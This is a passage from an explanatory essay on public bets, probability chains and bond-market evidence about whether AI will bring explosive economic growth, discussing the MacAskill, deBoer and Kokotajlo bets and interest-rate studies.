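Nor do a few quiet years count for much against the optimists. Suppose someone gave Barnett a 20% chance against Sanders in July 2023 and thought the jump equally likely at any time before 2043. With about 3.5 of the 19.5 years gone, their estimate should fall only to

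$$\frac{0.20 \times 16/19.5}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 16/19.5} \approx 0.17$$

Someone who expected the jump mostly in the 2030s should lower it even less.

Freddie deBoer, a writer who is sceptical of AI, has proposed a bet that would provide an earlier test. He offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that the American economy would stay "normal" until 14 February 2029. *zeshen's Shortform* reproduces several of the conditions. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%, real GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its level of February 2026, and labour productivity must not grow by more than 8% in any year. deBoer wins only if all the conditions hold, including one that no official occupational category loses half its jobs.

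The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning and thinks the promise about occupations was rash, because some small category could easily shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer defends his very wide limits by pointing out that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. Kling expects many or all of the limits to break within six to eight years, or by 2032 to 2034. Even if he is right, MacAskill's side could still lose, since productivity growth of 8% would break deBoer's limit but is little more than half the rate they need.

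## Why a bet on AI improvement that looks certain is still disputed

Todd argues that betting against deep learning has repeatedly been dangerous. Deep learning is the method behind today's AI models, in which large networks learn from data instead of following rules that people write. Caplan instead relied on his rule that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise. Both could be right, because Todd is describing one technology and Caplan is describing new technologies in general.

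Todd's examples are about what models can do. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because he thought no text explained this. GPT-4 answered the question correctly within a year or so. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, but o1 got 70% of them right about 18 months later. However, Todd picked cases where the doubters were wrong, and the same years produced failed hopes, such as call centres with no people by the end of 2023. His examples are a good reason not to bet that a model will still fail a particular test in three years, but they are much weaker evidence about jobs or growth.

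Caplan's record concerns promises, usually about how a product will make money or change people's lives. He didn't list the technologies he had in mind, so nobody can check the 95%. Most overpromised technologies never found many paying customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly sell more than $100 billion of AI a year between them, which puts AI in the minority that at least became large businesses. Electricity and the computer also became large businesses, yet neither brought a leading economy anywhere near 15% growth in a year, so Caplan's rule, which did badly on exams, may do much better on growth.

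### From better models to 15% growth

MacAskill and his partners break even on their bet if there is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2033, American output per person will have risen by 15% within a single year. Someone can be almost certain that models will improve and still think this is a bad bet. The chances below are made up to show why, and each one assumes that everything above it has happened.

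| What has to happen by the end of 2033 | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Models keep getting much better | 95% |
| They can do most office work reliably and cheaply | 40% |
| Firms hand most of that work over within a few years | 40% |
| The remaining bottlenecks are weak enough for output per person to jump by 15% in a year | 40% |

The chance that all four happen is

$$0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \approx 0.06$$

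At 4 to 1, someone with these beliefs should expect to lose about 70 cents of every dollar staked. Raising the 95% to 100% barely helps, so better evidence that models will improve wouldn't change this person's mind. Raising each of the three 40% estimates to 70% brings the combined probability to 33%, which makes the bet a good one. The bet breaks even when each of those estimates is about 60%. Two people who agree completely about the next model can therefore take opposite sides of the bet because they disagree moderately about what follows.

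Calculations like this can easily make an outcome look too unlikely. Splitting a step into several smaller ones, each with a reasonable-sounding probability, can lower the final probability. People also tend to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. If AI could do most office work cheaply, firms would be under much more pressure to adopt it than today, so 40% might be too low for the third step.

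Another problem is that the world might skip a step or get around it. If existing firms were slow to hand work over to AI, new firms that relied on it from the start might take their customers. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this whenever existing firms are slow. The chance of passing the third step then rises from 40% to 58%, and the total from 6% to 9%. If each of the three doubtful steps had a similar way around it, the total would be almost 19%, close to break-even. Believers in fast growth are often thinking of such alternatives, particularly AI that improves itself or designs the robots it needs. They still have to argue that a specific one would work before the deadline.

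### When winning is worth less

People may have good reasons to refuse a bet even when they think the odds are favourable. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project later published forecasts, gave one such reason in 2020. He thought there was about a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a "point of no return", after which he could no longer do much to influence how AI turned out. Money was useful to him only before that point, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth roughly nothing to him at any odds.

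A milder version of the argument applies to anyone who expects to be rich after winning. Suppose a believer stakes $1 to win $4, and a dollar won is worth only $k$ times as much to them as a dollar is today. If they lose, the world is still normal and they miss the whole dollar. They break even when $4kp = 1 - p$, or

$$p = \frac{1}{1+4k}$$

| Value of a dollar won ($k$) | Break-even chance at 4 to 1 |
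|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0 | 100% |

With $k$ at 0.25, a believer who puts the chance of explosive growth at 40% should turn down odds that look generous.

The same discount makes the sceptic more willing to bet. The sceptic wins $1 in a normal world and pays $4 only in a world where money matters less, so at $k = 0.25$ losing $4 feels like losing $1. They should accept whenever they think the chance is below 50%. A sceptic who offers 4 to 1 may therefore think the chance is well above the 20% implied by those odds, and so may a believer who refuses. We can infer what people believe from the stated odds only if $k$ is close to 1.

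How far $k$ falls depends on what the bet is about. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a common assumption in economics, $k$ is 0.25 for someone whose income has quadrupled. A single year of 15% growth lowers $k$ only to 0.87, which raises the break-even chance from 20% to 22%. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a good reason to refuse a bet on the arrival of AI that takes over the world, but a poor reason to refuse a bet on a first year of very fast growth, unless a believer expects the decisive moment to come at about the same time.

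### Loans, default and wording

A sceptic could try to solve this by paying the believer first, but Kokotajlo pointed out that he would do better with an ordinary low-interest loan. In reply, someone suggested that a sceptic could give a believer $100 immediately and get $1,000 back in 2035 if the world was still normal. Over 15 years, that is like borrowing at about 17% a year. With a bank loan at 5% a year, the believer would have to repay only $208, and he wouldn't have to repay the bank either if the world ended.

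It's hard to find a repayment that suits both sides. A believer who can borrow at 5% won't promise to repay more than $208. A sceptic who can earn 5% elsewhere won't accept $208, because the believer might win the bet or fail to pay. The bet makes financial sense for both only once the believer has borrowed as much as banks will lend. But banks stop lending at that point because they doubt the borrower can repay, and the sceptic should doubt it too. Some people accept such terms for the publicity. A man who made a €10,000 bet about whether AI would kill everyone said his main motive was signalling.

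Paying in advance can protect one side of a bet from default. Barnett sent Caplan $500 in January 2023 for their bet on exams, so Caplan can't lose money if Barnett disappears. But if Barnett wins, he has to trust Caplan to return the $500 and pay the winnings. Under their terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500 if either man dies or becomes unable to carry out the bet.

Bettors who pay in advance also lose the use of their money until the bet is settled, which distorts the prices of long-dated bets, including those on AI. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, the economist Basil Halperin illustrates this with presidential elections. Four years before an election, prediction markets often give hopeless candidates surprisingly good odds. If a candidate with no chance is trading at 5 cents, someone can bet against them by paying 95 cents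 to receive $1 after the election. That returns only 1.3% a year, less than a savings account might pay, so few people bother to correct the price.

The believer's expected winnings are lower if the loser might not pay or the bet's wording might be disputed. Suppose $k$ is 0.87, the loser has a 10% chance of not paying, and there is a 10% chance that a technicality makes the believer lose a bet they should have won. A $4 prize is then worth about $2.80, and the break-even chance rises from 20% to 26%. These problems could explain why someone with a 25% estimate refuses a bet at 4 to 1 odds, but not why someone who claims to be 80% sure refuses it.

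### Whether refusing to bet makes a belief untestable

Sceptics reply that if no bet is ever acceptable, nobody can find out whether the believer is wrong. The blog Strange Loop Canon asked why people who expect AI to kill everyone don't trade on that belief. They could, for instance, buy options that pay out if share prices crash, or bet on higher interest rates. Such bets could pay off if other investors started to worry before any catastrophe. A believer who rejects them has to assume that nobody else will be convinced in time.

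The blogger thought that believers who said they had no way to bet on their belief might be wrong, but he changed his mind. Someone who expects the day before the catastrophe to look like any other day has nothing to bet on. He also calls this belief unfalsifiable, since no event before the catastrophe could count against it. Believers who do expect warning signs can still go bankrupt in the market while waiting, if they are right too early.

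Explosive growth is easier to test than sudden extinction. Before output could rise by 15% in a year, firms would have to build many data centres, cut costs or replace workers, and statisticians would notice at least some of this. Kokotajlo's argument also gives him no reason to avoid naming dates. He suggested a non-monetary bet in which people who expected AI to take longer would spend five years acting as if he were right, and then he would act as if they were right.

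In a more heated forum exchange, a blogger who expected an "intelligence explosion" gave about 60% odds to growth well above 10% a year, and perhaps above 100%. A reader asked him to bet on something that would happen before 2028. He was less sure about anything that soon, but offered to bet that American GDP would grow by at least 10% in one of the next 15 years. Another reader objected that one fast year might be a rebound from a recession, and the blogger was open to changing the terms.

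A critic found this offer absurdly timid. The blogger had described AI research capacity growing 95-trillion-fold in a decade, yet he wanted 15 years to see a single year of 10% growth. The critic concluded that he was extremely risk-averse, didn't believe what he wrote, or was hiding caveats. The blogger answered that the 95-trillion figure only illustrated what would happen if a 25-fold yearly increase continued, and that he wouldn't be shocked if the explosion took about a decade. He put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%.

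The critic was partly unfair, because a 60% chance that something eventually happens is compatible with a chance below 50% that it happens by 2029. But readers of the original essay could easily have thought its author expected such growth within a few years. Pressing him for a bet was useful even though no money changed hands, because it produced a date and a rough probability.

### Interest rates as a very large bet

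Millions of investors already have money at stake on long-run growth, whether or not they think about AI. In Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, the authors use real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to infer what these investors expect. The "EMH" is the efficient-market hypothesis, according to which prices already reflect the available information because anyone who knew better could profit by trading on it. A standard formula connects interest rates to growth:

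$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how much people discount the future simply because it is the future, $g$ is the growth they expect, and $\gamma$ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

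The risk of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth should raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction would make all shares worthless.

At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake. They also showed that in four rich countries, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. But rates and growth both fell over the same few decades, so this pattern may be much weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of data points.

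The 31% example assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. If they aren't, the rate is a weak guide to its probability. A bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to people who had become very rich, so the possibility of a boom has only a limited effect on what they will pay for the bond today. The table uses the same values of $\rho$ and $\gamma$ and assumes that growth stays at 2% a year for ten years and then may jump to 30% for twenty, with everyone sharing equally in the gains.

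| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 21% |

A low interest rate is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider a boom nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they give it a 5% or a 20% chance. The rates implied by those two probabilities differ by less than a percentage point, and other influences on interest rates could easily hide that difference.

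### Why efficient markets need not mean a long wait

A forum reply to Chow and his co-authors accepts that transformative AI would make money nearly worthless, but argues that this weakens their case. If an asset paid $100 the day after such AI arrived, nobody would want to own it on that day, so nobody should pay much for it beforehand, however sure they are of the date. Investors who foresee the change might spend more and save less, but tens of millions of people would have to do this to move interest rates.

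A trader could still profit if interest rates rose before AI arrived, but that is mostly a bet on when other people will change their minds. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects bond traders to change theirs eventually, according to the Future of Life Institute, which also reports that his fund was managing about $1.5 billion in 2025 and had earned 47%. One commenter on the forum reply knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and bought shares in AI companies rather than betting on interest rates, because the returns were better. Looking only at bonds would miss these investors. But the same commenter thought most of the money in both the stock and bond markets belonged to people who didn't expect explosive growth.

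The efficient-market hypothesis is also more reliable for events that investors have seen many times. Bond traders, who have a lot of practice at forecasting central banks' decisions, have almost none at forecasting industrial revolutions. Halperin himself considers markets a useful outside opinion but accepts that they are worse at pricing things that take a long time to pay off.

The link between growth and interest rates is less certain than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of today's goods, an extra dollar would matter less in a richer future. But if growth brought new goods that people valued very highly, such as a drug that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

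The distribution of the gains matters too. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. In the model, the premium investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Chow and his co-authors had argued that inequality wouldn't matter so much, because the people who became rich would have the most influence on prices.

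Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reaches the opposite result. In its model, people who own more wealth when AI arrives control more of its labour, so everyone competes to accumulate wealth beforehand, which pushes interest rates up well in advance. If reasonable changes to a model can reverse the effect, a low interest rate isn't enough by itself to settle the question.

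### What bond markets did in 2025 and 2026

Halperin points out in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, its highest in 20 to 25 years. He still thinks the rate is far below what investors would demand if they were confident of 30% growth within the next couple of decades. He doesn't think anyone can use interest rates to distinguish 5% growth from 2 or 3%.

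AI almost certainly doesn't explain the whole rise in rates from 1.6%. If it did, the rise would be consistent with the perceived chance of a boom increasing from zero to nearly 30%, by the table's method. Halperin attributes much of the increase since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. AI companies also push rates up by borrowing to build data centres, and a Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Heavy borrowing shows that these companies expect large profits, but they could earn them without national growth reaching even 5%.

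Rates can also move around the release of a particular model. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple formula predicts that yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) would rise if investors expected faster growth after each release. Yields instead fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some long-term bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

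Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases for which forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. The changes in yields around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been chance.

To check whether the overall fall could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time using 30. A test that makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models gave 8% and 15%. Many of the periods around releases also overlap, because there were 30 releases in 38 months. The evidence that investors react to new models is suggestive but not overwhelming.

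It is even harder to tell what the reaction means. In a simple model, it would mean that the average release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to become more pessimistic about growth whenever AI progress looked faster, though they might if they expected AI to put people out of work.

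*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, offers a different explanation. Faster growth raises the American government's tax revenue much more than its spending. According to official budget estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions. Good news about AI could therefore make government debt safer, and investors would accept a lower return on it.

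They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Elsewhere in the same article they put the fall in yields at about 1 point, so the estimate is rough. The effect would also shrink if Congress used the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. An earlier version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, found that yields on corporate bonds also fell, which safer government debt explains less directly.

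The type of model may also matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which companies keep under their own control, but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This may be because closed models concentrate the gains among a few shareholders while open ones spread them more widely, which would fit Maresca's later model.

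If either the budget explanation or Maresca's is right, investors could expect AI to raise growth and still accept low interest rates. Low rates would then be weaker evidence against fast growth than Chow and his co-authors thought in 2023.

Bond prices are even less useful for judging MacAskill's bet, which depends on a single year of 15% growth. By the simple formula, a 20% chance of one such year would raise the 30-year real rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the average movement around the release of a new model.
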